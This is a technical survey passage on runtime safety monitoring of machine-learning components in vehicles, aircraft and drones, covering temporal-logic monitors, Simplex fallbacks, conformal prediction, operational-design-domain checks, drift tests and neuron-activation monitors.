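Some properties remain undecided even with perfect observations. In *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues, 2018), a monitor returns "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise.

A monitor can never return a verdict other than "unknown" for the property "every request is acknowledged". If a request is waiting, the acknowledgement may still come, and if none is waiting, a later request may never be acknowledged. So no finite trace can show that the property holds or that it is violated. "The car eventually brakes for every pedestrian in its path" has the same defect. Even a car that has just hit someone has not yet violated it, because the car may still brake later.

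A deadline repairs the property:

G (request ⇒ F[0,0.5] answer)

The repaired rule requires an answer to each request within half a second. It is a safety property because a single late answer violates it permanently.

A common definition calls a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still lead to a final verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, argue that properties that fail this test can still be worth monitoring, because they may be decidable on some runs. They therefore build monitors that detect when a verdict is no longer possible and stop, which frees computing power on a small robot. Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility.

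Researchers define monitorability differently. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos et al., 2019) discusses the property "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". A monitor can report a violation as soon as a failure occurs. But if the system runs forever without failing or succeeding, it violates the property and the monitor never reports it. Only some definitions count this property as monitorable. The paper treats monitorability as a scale of guarantees, from a monitor that is merely never wrong to one that detects every violation. Anyone judging a monitor should therefore ask which violations it is certain to detect, not just whether its property is "monitorable".

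A deadline makes a verdict possible, but the verdict may come only when the deadline expires. With the lane-keeping formula above, that can be up to 10 seconds after the car has strayed, and a car moving at 15 m/s travels 15 metres in each of those seconds. Such a verdict can still be used to assess the controller, but it comes too late to keep the car on the road. To prevent harm, the deadline must leave enough time for the fallback to work before the harm occurs.

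A monitor can provide some information before the verdict is final. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) replaces the single robustness value with an interval. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) adapts the method to a related logic and guarantees that the interval contains the final value at every step. For a formula that begins with "always", the upper end of the interval is the smallest margin so far. Over the four readings in the table, this upper end falls from 13.75 to 7.75, 0.75 and −1.25 metres. Only the last value proves a violation, but the fall is visible from the second reading.

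### Rules about objects in images

STL describes a fixed set of signals, but the number of pedestrians in a camera image varies. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers could define separate signals in STL for a fixed number of objects, but could not write a monitor for arbitrarily many.

Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) adds formulas that can refer to "every object in this image" or "some object in this image", and to each object's identity, class and confidence score. They can also store one time and compare it with another, so a rule can follow the same object from image to image. A further extension, spatio-temporal quality logic, adds the boxes that a detector draws around objects, including their area, position and overlap.

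PerceMon is a tool that checks such formulas while the system runs. Its developers tested it with an object detector and a tracker in CARLA, a driving simulator, on two rules:

- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image, the previous image contains the same object with a confidence above 0.7.
- The box around each object overlaps with that object's box in the previous image by at least 30%.

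Checking either rule took about 7 microseconds per image with two objects, and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten. That is fast enough for a camera that takes ten images per second, but the time grows exponentially with the number of different objects that a formula refers to. Balakrishnan and colleagues report these times but not how many detector errors the rules caught.

The first rule shows how much the wording matters. It compares a detected object with earlier images, so if a pedestrian disappears from the detections for one image, the violation appears only when the pedestrian returns, and never appears if the pedestrian doesn't return. The property listed earlier for a missed pedestrian checks from the previous image to the current one, so it catches the disappearance at once. The first rule can also raise a false alarm, for example when someone steps out from behind a parked van and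 is correctly detected for the first time in the middle of the image.

These rules still check only consistency. Without the ground truth, a monitor cannot confirm any of the three errors that *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists for a single image: a missed object, a wrong class or a wrong size. A richer language has the same limit, but it makes requirements precise enough to apply to more than one product. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes a similar logic partly to compare different perception systems against the same requirements.

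### Why the fallback sets the bound

The distance of 26.25 metres depends on what the car does after the alarm. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs about 36 metres. If the fallback is to hand control to a driver who takes 2 seconds to start braking on a dry road, the car needs 48.75 metres, and an alarm at a gap of 40 metres is too late. Engineers therefore have to choose the fallback before they can set the bound.

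The Simplex architecture is built around this dependence. Lui Sha gave a well-known account of it in 2001. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides it into three parts:

- A high-performance controller, which may be a learned component, normally drives the system.
- A high-assurance controller keeps the system stable and safe, possibly at the cost of performance.
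- A decision module observes the state and the proposed actions. It switches to the high-assurance controller if those actions could be unsafe, and back again once the system is safe and stable.

The decision module has to switch while the high-assurance controller can still succeed. Control engineers describe the states from which a controller brings the system to its safe target as the controller's region of attraction. The part of it in which the system also stays safe on the way is the recoverable region. For the braking car on a dry road, with *v* in metres per second, the recoverable region contains every combination of speed and gap for which:

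gap > 0.5*v* + *v*²/12

This condition does not refer to the neural network, so the bound stays valid if engineers retrain the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, not making the controller fully verifiable. The controller may act only while the conditions that support its use hold.

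In a Simplex architecture, the decision module and the fallback must be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. If the fallback were another large neural network, they would have two components they cannot verify. A second copy of the same network would not solve the problem either, because redundant computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Simplex instead uses a different, simpler algorithm that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. In aviation this approach is called run-time assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to use it for aircraft with complex functions.

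A cautious proof makes the system less useful because, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the fallback's certified region limits how much freedom the learned controller gets. If engineers can prove a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the car has to brake at 36 metres even on dry days, when 26 metres would be enough. Jäger and colleagues address this for mobile robots by preparing several fallback controllers and computing the safe region for the current conditions while the robot drives. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

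Switching back to the learned controller needs a separate condition, because if the car did so as soon as the margin was slightly positive, the learned controller could immediately use up the margin again. A safety filter avoids the full switch by correcting individual commands, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. But Jäger and colleagues warn that such filters introduce chattering, which is rapid back-and-forth changes in the control commands.

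The guarantee also covers only what the monitor can measure. If a person steps onto the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car is outside the recoverable region from the first reading, and switching to braking cannot prevent a collision. The safety argument therefore needs either an assumption about how suddenly people appear or a lower speed where they may be hidden.

### Predicting a violation

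The stopping-distance rule assumes that the obstacle stays where it is. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or may walk into the road, and a monitor that anticipated the second case would have more time to respond. A learned model can predict such movement, but its predictions can be wrong, so the monitor also needs an estimate of how wrong they could be.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that measures this on earlier runs. Lindemann and colleagues apply it directly to the robustness value:

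1. Engineers collect calibration runs that they have not used to train the predictor. They stop each run at a fixed moment, let the model predict the rest and calculate the robustness of the predicted run.
2. They subtract the robustness that the run actually had. The difference is the score, and a positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort the scores and choose one near the top. With *K* calibration runs and a permitted error of δ, it is the score at position (*K* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For 99 runs and 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. Call its value C.
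4. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm unless the predicted robustness is greater than C.

If C is 3 metres, a predicted margin of 5 metres counts as at least 2 metres, and the car drives on. A predicted margin of 2 metres triggers the alarm. C serves the same purpose as the 2-metre range error in the stopping-distance example, but it comes from data instead of a sensor's data sheet.

If the new run comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score. This holds even for a poor predictor, but a poor predictor produces a large C and many alarms. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so there is no finite C for an error of 5%.

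Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds, using 5,680 calibration flights and an error of 5%. In 100 test flights, the aircraft never broke the limit after the monitor had predicted safety. In CARLA, they had only 200 calibration runs for each of two lane-keeping controllers. For a rule limiting the distance from the lane centre, the monitor wrongly predicted safety in one of 100 runs with the first controller and in none with the second.

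Their other version of the method bounds each future state before calculating the robustness, so an engineer can see which part of a formula is at risk and when. But it divides the 5% among all the predicted moments. With 200 moments, each gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The researchers had enough runs for the aircraft but not for the car. Zhao and colleagues later avoided this division by scoring each run only by its largest scaled error.

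The 95% guarantee applies to all runs, so it limits runs in which the property fails without an alarm to 5% of the total. If only one run in 100 leads to a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets that limit. For rare dangers, engineers need either a much smaller permitted error, which requires many more calibration runs, or a limit on the share of dangerous runs that the monitor misses. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) aims to do the second. A model that processes both images and text judges a picture of the planned route as safe or unsafe, and the method calibrates that judgement to keep the probability of missing an unsafe route low.

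The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Cairoli and colleagues give the example of a vehicle at a junction where turning left or right is safe and driving straight on breaks a rule. If vehicles drive straight on in only 4% of runs, the predictions for that case could all be wrong without violating a 95% guarantee. Their method sorts the predicted runs by manoeuvre and calculates a separate interval for each. In their experiments, it gave much narrower intervals, but every manoeuvre needs its own calibration runs, and runs of rare manoeuvres are the hardest to collect.

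Prediction seems worth this effort. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) compared monitors for a limit on one flight quantity. A monitor that used the predicted value did better than one that used the current value, and the share of missed dangers stayed below the theoretical bound.

### When operation no longer resembles calibration

The ranking argument fails if the new run comes from different conditions. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with the F-16 by adding random noise to a recorded flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. They wanted a bound that would hold in 80% of cases. The standard direct method's bound held in fewer than that, and a corrected version reached the target.

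The correction requires an upper limit on how far operation differs from calibration. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to the same event. With 99 calibration runs and a permitted error of 5%, the effect is as follows:

| Total variation distance | Score to use as C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest |
| 0.03 | 98th smallest |
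| 0.04 | The largest |
| 0.05 or more | No finite value, however many runs there are |

A distance of 0.05 is small. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues moved the 20-centimetre square in which a robot arm finds its box by one centimetre in each of two directions, and the distance between the old and new distributions of starting positions was almost 0.1. The distance between the score distributions can be smaller, because many starting positions lead to similar prediction errors, so the researchers estimated it from the scores. But this took hundreds of runs under the new conditions, which a team about to release its first car does not have.

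Two papers build on this work. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that widens its prediction bounds to allow for a moderate shift, calculates the lowest robustness within those bounds and overrides the controller if that value is negative. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) work on STL rules that a program learns from data. Their method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions, and it too needs some data from those conditions.

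Once the monitor is in service, its interventions make such data harder to collect. If the car brakes after an alarm, nobody learns whether it would otherwise have hit the pedestrian, so the logs show what happens without intervention only for runs without an alarm. Developers can get the missing data from simulations or test drives, or by letting the monitor run silently for a while in cars with a human driver.

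## Checking the operating conditions and the input data

The simplest monitors for a learned component check its operating conditions and input data before it produces an output. Many of these checks compare values with fixed limits, so engineers can verify them like conventional software.

### From a written domain to measured ranges

A vision-based landing system shows how engineers turn an ODD into rules. The system calculates an aircraft's position from the position of the runway in a camera image, so a neural network first has to find the runway. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, describe how to set the operating conditions for this task and how to check a collection of images against them. Dario and colleagues built a monitor for the same task. It checks whether the aircraft is inside a landing cone, which six ranges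 define:

| Variable | Permitted range | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) | Satellite positioning |
| Vertical angle of the path | −3.8° to −2.2° | Satellite positioning |
| Lateral angle of the path | −4° to 4° | Satellite positioning |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Inertial sensors |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors |

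The camera supplies none of these values. Because the limits on the path are angles, the permitted region narrows as the aircraft approaches. At the far end, the 4° limit allows the aircraft to be roughly 400 metres to one side.

The written domain includes other conditions besides the cone. The aircraft may be inside only one runway's cone, that runway must have its distinctive markings and be fully visible, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather. Dario and colleagues checked only the cone. The public image collection they used, LARD, gives the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day for each image, but not the weather or lighting. For an aircraft in service, engineers would need to name another source, such as a visibility sensor or the airport's weather report, before a monitor could enforce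 the weather condition.

Dario and colleagues also checked the training data against the rules. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) were inside the cone, and the team removed the rest before training. Otherwise the detector would have learned partly from views it should never receive in service, and a later check for resemblance to the training data could have accepted those views. Applying the ODD rules to the training set takes little effort because it needs only the recorded positions, so it makes sense to do it before designing any other monitor.

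Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tested similar rules in flight. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, trained a network to detect people on a landing pad for air taxis and flew it on a drone. They set the limits from the available training data and their own judgement, and each limit stands for an effect on the image:

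| Variable | Limit | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | People appear smaller from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast movement blurs the image |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | A tilted camera changes the shape of a person |
| Position | Inside marked zones on the airfield | Elsewhere, trees, streets and cars appear in the background |

Checking even a simple range may require some calculation. The drone's satellite receiver measured altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, not the ground, so the monitor subtracted the terrain height given by a map. Any error in the map would affect the verdict.

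The drone made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins, and took 6,993 images. The researchers labelled 587 of these by hand. On all the labelled images, the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of people it found) was 0.51. On the images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

The improvement is large partly because six of the twelve test flights deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Images taken outside the limits should be rarer in ordinary service, so filtering them out would raise the average less. The detector still missed about one person in eight under permitted conditions, and range checks cannot reduce that number. The design relies on a pilot, who gets a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the last 30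 seconds. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot in these tests.

### The system's domain or the component's

Engineers disagree about whether an operational design domain (ODD) should describe the whole system or the data that reaches the learned component. The term comes from the car industry, where it described the conditions for an entire automated driving system. EASA's 2024 guidance uses "operational domain" for the system and "operational design domain" for the learned component. In the drone tests, the aircraft was allowed to fly at up to 100 metres, but the detector's ODD ended at 50 metres, so nobody should have relied on the detector above that height.

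*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023) argues for defining the domain through data. It starts from the aircraft's domain and allocates part of it to each layer below, down to the individual model. In the paper's example, a learned component handles take-off at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds up to Mach 0.4. There is too little take-off data for airports below sea level, so the model's own domain begins at 0 feet. At −500 feet the component still has to work, but it must use something other than the model, and a monitor that checked only the aircraft's limits would wrongly allow the model's output to be used.

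The example also shows why a separate range for each variable may not be enough. A speed of zero and an altitude of 15,000 feet are each within range, but the combination is impossible because no runway exists at that altitude. EASA's definition therefore allows the range of one variable to depend on another. A wrong unit or scale can also turn a forbidden value into a permitted one, as when 20,000 feet reaches the model as 2,000. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the value with one from a different kind of source.

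Neither level helps if engineers have left out a variable that matters. For example, an aircraft at 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3 in warmer air than the training data represent is still inside both ranges, but the model gives the answer that would suit Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a runtime monitor may be unable to detect such cases. If engineers had known that temperature mattered, they would have included it in the domain. Engineers have to find the missing variable through testing and by analysing data from service.

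If the domain of a camera-based component is defined by its inputs, the definition has to describe images. Cappi and colleagues translate system conditions into image properties that engineers can verify. Some of these properties come from geometry, because the aircraft's position and attitude determine where the runway should appear in the image. However, a monitor that receives only the image would have to find the runway before it could check the runway's position, and finding the runway is the detector's task.

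Limits on the system's variables can detect that an aircraft is too far to one side, even if its image is clear, but they cannot detect a dirty lens. On the drone's last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera. The drone still met the limits on height, speed and angle because it flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera vertical. Limits on the image can detect the blur, whatever its cause, but not a speed or position that has no visible effect on the image. A camera-based component needs both kinds of limit, and its specification should state the level of each one.

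### Summary properties of an image

Checking an image against the training data requires numbers that describe it. Torens and colleagues chose four after interviewing experts on perception, and scaled each to a value between 0 and 1:

- **Brightness.** The monitor converts the image to grey, averages all the pixels and divides by 255.
- **Saturation.** It averages the strength of the colours in the same way. Low values may indicate haze.
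- **Entropy.** It calculates the share *p* of pixels at each of the 256 levels of grey, adds up −*p* log₂ *p* over all levels and divides the sum by 8, its maximum. Low values indicate poor contrast.
- **Edge amount.** It applies a Laplace filter, which highlights abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and calculates the share of pixels whose filtered value is at least 25.

The developers calculate each property for all training images and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. They set limits that exclude the extremes, where the model has had too little training data to be trusted. During operation, the monitor calculates the same properties for each new image and rejects the image if any value falls outside the limits for that property.

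Every extra property adds rejections. If the limits cut off 1% at each end, each property rejects about 2% of images that resemble the training data. Four properties together reject between 2% and 8%, depending on how often the same image falls outside the limits for several properties.

Separate limits can also miss an unusual combination. Torens and colleagues address this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the way the properties vary together:

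*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* contains the properties of the new image, *μ* their averages in training and Σ their variances and covariances. Suppose brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both brightness and number of edges has a distance of about 1.6. If it is 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness but 1.5 below in number of edges, the distance is about 4.7. The second distance is much larger because that combination was rare in training, although neither value is unusual on its own. Glare or a dirty lens could produce such an image.

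In the flight with tape over the lens, brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those in the normal flights, and only the amount of edges changed. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01 and its lowest value without the tape was 0.1, so a threshold between the two would have separated the images perfectly. This was a single, severe fault, and a faint smear might not leave such a gap. The monitor would probably have missed the tape if the experts had listed only the other three properties.

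All four properties describe the image as a whole, so a small object hardly affects them. In an image of 752 by 480 pixels, the size SMIRK's camera produces, a figure 20 pixels wide and 60 high covers 0.3% of the area. Changing all its pixels from black to white would raise the brightness by only 0.003. A person in unfamiliar clothes therefore barely changes the brightness, even if the detector fails to recognise them.

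### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, can respond to the content of an image as well as its general appearance. The monitor rejects an image if the reconstruction error exceeds a limit. A common measure of this error is the average squared difference over all pixels.

Ferreira and colleagues describe two variants. One applies an outlier test to a compressed version of the image, a few numbers that represent its main features. The other detects unusual movement by combining an autoencoder with optical flow, which measures how points move from one image to the next. Other researchers used reconstruction in a simulation to recognise unexpected conditions, such as a change of weather, and so predict an autonomous car's mistakes.

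An autoencoder learns patterns from the training images, so it is more likely than a check of summary properties to detect unusual content. But averaging the error over all pixels can hide a small object, and a network that reconstructs edges and surfaces well may also reconstruct an object that was not in the training images. Developers should therefore test the autoencoder on objects relevant to the hazard as well as on damaged images.

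### Testing batches for gradual drift

If a camera loses a little brightness every month, each image may stay within the limits for a long time even though the distribution of images has shifted. Torens and colleagues quote an objective in EASA's guidance that requires the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. Kaakai and colleagues also recommend drift monitoring, even for ordinary inputs inside the model's domain.

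A standard way to detect such a change is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For brightness, it works as follows:

1. Developers store brightness values from a reference set, such as the images on which the component passed its acceptance tests.
2. The monitor collects the values from a batch of recent images.
3. For every brightness level, it calculates the share of images below that level in each set. The largest difference between the two shares is the test statistic, *D*.
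4. It reports drift if *D* exceeds a limit. For two sets of *n* independent images and a false alarm rate of 5%, the limit is about 1.36 × √(2/*n*).

If 60% of recent images are darker than the old median, *D* is at least 0.10. With 1,000 images in each set, the limit is 0.06, so the test detects the change. With 100, the limit is 0.19, so the test could miss a change of this size.

The images in a batch must also be reasonably independent. At ten images per second, 1,000 consecutive images cover less than two minutes of one drive, and a single tunnel could make the whole batch look dark. Developers should take images from many drives instead. They also have to account for repeated testing. Testing four properties daily, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce about one false alarm every five days, even without drift.

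A batch test comes too late to protect the car from an error on a particular image, so its alarm should lead to maintenance or new tests rather than emergency braking. The test also cannot distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. For example, more driving in winter will change the brightness values whether or not the detector works well in winter light.

The table compares the checks described so far. Where Ferreira and colleagues cover a method, the entries reflect their findings. The other entries follow from the data that each check uses.

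| Threat | Rules on operating conditions | Summary properties | Reconstruction error | Batch tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place, height, speed or angle | Yes, if a sensor measures it | Only if the image changes enough | Only if the image changes enough | Only if it becomes frequent |
| Blur, noise, glare or fog | Only conditions that another sensor measures | Yes, if strong | Yes, if strong | Yes, including a slow build-up |
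| Known object with an unusual appearance, such as an overturned truck | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Object of a class the model does not know, such as a dog on the road | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Image altered to mislead the model | No | Rarely | Unreliable | Rarely |
| Familiar image that the model gets wrong | No | No | No | No |

### Learning the conditions in which the component fails

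The limits so far describe what is permitted or familiar. Engineers can instead look for the conditions in which the component fails and train a monitor to recognise them. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) does this with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that tests learned components in simulation. The paper applies VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller corrects the steering.

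1. The researchers described the possible situations in a short program. The time ranged from 6 am to 6 pm, cloud and rain varied, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees off course.
2. They ran 500 simulations. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.
3. They kept only data that an aircraft could observe reliably during operation. They left out the camera images and the network's answers, because the monitor was supposed to judge whether those could be trusted.
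4. They labelled each moment according to what happened afterwards. After a gap of 5 time steps, the requirement had to hold in at least 8 of the next 10. The gap gives the fallback time to take over.
5. An algorithm fitted a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about the measured values. The researchers weighted its errors so that it gave more false alarms but missed fewer dangerous situations.

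The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It gave most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. There were far fewer alarms under heavy cloud, when no shadow appeared. The runway detector's ODD requires clear daylight, so a common-sense rule would have allowed the conditions in which TaxiNet was least reliable.

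Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the centreline near the markers 1,000 feet along the runway, where black skid marks covered the white line. The researchers added skid marks to the monitor's data and had it process 10 time steps at once. In the example run they show, the new monitor switched to a safe controller after the aircraft had been on the marks for a while, and back to TaxiNet afterwards.

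The experiment shows that simulation can reveal limits nobody had written down, and that a readable monitor helps engineers find the cause. It is weaker evidence of how reliable such a monitor is, because Torfah and colleagues show example runs but give no rates of missed dangers or false alarms. Their safe controller only imitated human control. Even a coarse division of the variables gives 6,144 combinations, so 500 simulations leave many of them untested. A real aircraft would also need a reliable source of information about skid marks, which the simulator supplied. The follow-up paper *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the component does not endanger the system. Under that definition, engineers have to discover the ODD by testing instead of deciding it themselves, as they do with a written ODD.

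If no simulator is available, engineers can damage existing images artificially. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, present a seven-step process for this, developed mainly at the University of York:

1. Identify what could degrade the inputs, and define a transformation that imitates it.
2. Apply the transformations at several strengths, in every combination.
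3. Measure the component's performance on each degraded dataset.
4. Label each dataset by comparing that performance with thresholds from the safety analysis.
5. Divide the labelled images into training and test data.
6. Train the monitor to predict the label from an image.
7. Test the monitor.

Their example is a network that recognises seven German speed limit signs with an accuracy of 98%. The researchers added haze and blur. For haze, they mixed each pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*:

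*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*

At a strength *ε* of 0.4, a pixel value of 100 mixed with a fog value of 200 becomes 140. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur, each including zero, gave 25 versions of each of 4,110 images, or 102,750 in total.

| Accuracy of the sign classifier | Assumed response | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Normal driving | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Lower top speed | 7 |
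| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

The monitor, another neural network, chose the right row for 92% of the test images. A monitor that always output "normal driving" would have scored about 60%, since 15 of the 25 datasets have that label.

The monitor would probably score below 92% on the road. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test data, so most test images had other versions of the same photograph in the training data. The strengths of haze and blur were also the same in both. Dario and colleagues avoided a similar problem by never splitting images of the same runway between training and validation data. A stricter test of the York monitor would use new signs, intermediate strengths and real fog, which does not cover an image evenly. The number of images grows quickly as more kinds of damage are covered, and five factors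 at five strengths each would produce 3,125 datasets and almost 13 million images.

The thresholds were assumptions for the demonstration. At 70% accuracy, a vehicle driving normally would misread up to three signs in ten, which few safety analysts would accept. Vardal and colleagues also suggest that a monitor could wait for several high-risk images before giving a warning, since a single wrong answer may not affect the vehicle.

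Developers can also train monitors on real failures. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor trained on the sequences of images and vehicle data that preceded earlier disengagements, when an autonomous car's automatic control ended. Such data avoid the gap between simulation and reality, but a developer must first let enough failures happen.

### No information about the model's response

Input checks are limited because they don't take into account how the model processes a particular input. If two detectors receive the same foggy image, the check gives the same verdict for both, even if only one finds the pedestrian. In the runway experiment, the summary-property check rejected many foggy or noisy images that the detector handled correctly. It is more dangerous when a check accepts a familiar image that the model gets wrong.

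Monitors trained on failures reduce this problem, because their labels depend on the component's own performance. But the York process gives every image in a dataset the same label. If the classifier reads 65% of the signs in a dataset correctly, the monitor is trained to give the same warning for all of them. The labels also become outdated when the component changes. Boeing's network performed much better in the afternoon after researchers retrained it on images with shadows. A monitor trained on the old network would still switch off the retrained one on clear afternoons, so each retraining requires new failure data and a new test of the monitor.

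Ferreira and colleagues conclude that input checks work well if the ODD is clearly defined and the model makes almost no errors within it. The drone's detector, which missed 13% of people inside its ODD, does not meet the second condition. For such a component, engineers also need signals from the model itself, such as its internal activations.

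## Checking the model's internal activations

Two neural networks can learn from the same images, reach the same accuracy and still fail on different inputs. Ferreira and colleagues give this as the reason for monitoring a model's hidden layers, since part of what a model has learned is in its weights and cannot be determined from the training data alone. The same image can therefore produce normal activations in one network and unusual ones in the other.

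A hidden layer is a group of neurons, each of which produces a number. Early layers respond to details such as edges and textures, and later layers respond to combinations of these details that are closer to the final answer. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero).

Three widely used methods monitor a trained network without retraining it. Developers run the training data through the network again, record the activations of a chosen layer and store a summary of them for each class. The methods differ in what this summary contains. During operation, the monitor checks whether new activations fit the summary.

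### Patterns of active neurons

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store only which neurons are on:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, write 1 for every neuron that is on and 0 for every other. Four neurons with the values 0.7, 0, 2.1 and 0 give the pattern 1010.
3. Store the patterns separately for each class.
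4. Add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance *γ* of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ, so 1010 and 1000 are at distance 1.
5. During operation, raise an alarm if the new pattern is not in the store for the predicted class.

Step 4 is necessary because 40 neurons allow about a trillion patterns, and a correct image can easily produce a new one. To choose *γ*, Cheng and colleagues increase it until an alarm on a separate set of labelled images is likely to coincide with a real error. They tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of them wrong. The last column below follows from their figures:

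| *γ* | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | About 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | About 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | About 16% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that the monitor with *γ* = 2 raises no alarm on 99.4% of images and that nearly a third of its alarms are justified. But it misses about five errors in six. Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a missed error, which the two columns they report do not show.

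The original method stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for sets of yes/no values, which limits it to about 200 neurons in practice. For larger layers, it monitors only the neurons that most influence the predicted class's score. In the last hidden layer, that influence is usually the weight between the neuron and the output. A stop sign monitor, for example, used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. Later versions don't use the diagram. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* explains that a computer can find the positions where two patterns differ with a single logical operation (XOR) and count them. It also reports that a team from universities and industry used such patterns to build detectors that outperformed other techniques.

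An on/off pattern records values of 0.1 and 50 identically. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) therefore uses two bits per neuron to record which of four ranges the value falls in. It also describes monitors that tolerate small perturbations. However, with two bits per neuron, the Hamming distance no longer reliably reflects how far apart two values are. If the ranges are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbours 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one.

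### Boxes around correct predictions

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that stores the range of each neuron's values. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three correctly detected pedestrians produced the activations (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 2.2) and (1.4, 2.6). The lowest and highest values give a box that runs from 1.0 to 1.4 for the first neuron and from 2.0 to 2.6 for the second.

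A new image produces (1.3, 2.9), and the network answers "pedestrian". The first value is inside its range, but the second is 0.3 too high, so the monitor rejects the answer. If this was in fact a pedestrian, the alarm was needless, and developers might enlarge the box to prevent it. Suppose another image, of a road sign that the network mistakes for a pedestrian, produces (1.55, 1.8):

| Each side moved out by | First neuron | Second neuron | Pedestrian (1.3, 2.9) | Road sign (1.55, 1.8) |
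|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the width | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.0 to 2.6 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 20% | 0.92 to 1.48 | 1.88 to 2.72 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 50% | 0.8 to 1.6 | 1.7 to 2.9 | Accepted | Accepted |

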